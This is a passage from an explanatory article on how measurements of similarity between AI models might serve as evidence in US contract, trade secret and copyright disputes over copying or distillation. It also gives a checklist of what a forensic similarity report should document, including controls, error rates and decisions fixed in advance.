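Anthropic based its February complaint on its terms of service and regional restrictions, and neither of its reports cites a court or regulator that has ruled on model similarity as evidence. In the United States, a distance could matter to contract, trade secret and copyright claims, but it would help answer a different question in each.

An owner may not need a distance in a contract claim. Opening accounts under false names can breach the terms even if nobody trains a model on the answers. A distance matters if the terms forbid training a competing model, because the owner then has to show that the answers entered the training data. Someone who bought transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

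A trade secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and misappropriation through acquisition, use or disclosure. Private weights fit this description well, and a close match after aligning the units would be strong evidence that the suspect contains them. Distillation is harder to fit because the owner shows the model's answers to its customers and US federal law allows reverse engineering. But deceiving the owner to gain access can count as improper means, and the evidence for that is in the account records.

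In copyright cases, US courts often infer copying from access to the original and similarity between the works. A distance could help establish similarity, while query logs or a leaked file would show access. The owner would also have to establish that the copied material is protected, which is uncertain for weights produced by an automatic process. Independent creation is a defence to copyright and trade secret claims. Control models are directly relevant to that defence because they show how similar an independently created model can be.

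Courts also have to decide whether to admit the measurement. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors for judging scientific evidence, including whether anyone has tested the method, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it. An expert who reported a correlation of 0.927 without a threshold or an error rate would be easy to challenge.

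### What a report of the measurement should state

Another examiner should be able to repeat the measurement from the report. It should cover:

- **Access.** State whether the examiner had the suspect's weights or only a query service, identify the file by its checksum or the service by its version and date, and mention any sign that the host filtered or forwarded requests.
- **Inputs.** Give their number and source, who chose them and when, and whether the suspect's owner could have seen them before the test. If they must stay secret, a neutral expert should be able to inspect them.
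- **Metric.** Give the formula, the direction if it isn't symmetric, the layers or outputs compared, and how the examiner aligned the units.
- **Controls.** Name every control model and describe what it shares with the victim, including its data, architecture, training recipe and accuracy. Count models from one family or training run as related.
- **Error rates.** Report how often the complete procedure flagged independent models and missed known copies, with the upper confidence limit on each rate. For a search through many models, give the number searched.
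- **Other explanations.** Discuss a common ancestor, the reverse direction, permitted use, similar data and rigged inputs, and state which evidence rules each one out. List those that remain possible.
- **Decisions made in advance.** Show with a timestamp when the examiner fixed the inputs, metric, controls and threshold, and disclose every test tried, including those that found nothing.

The conclusion should be no broader than the evidence. If a suspect's weights are closer to the victim's than the weights of 99 suitable control models are, the examiner could write that an independent model from the same population would be the closest one time in 100, and that the result supports shared weights. They could add that the weights don't show which developer had them first, and recommend checking the licence and the dated checkpoints.
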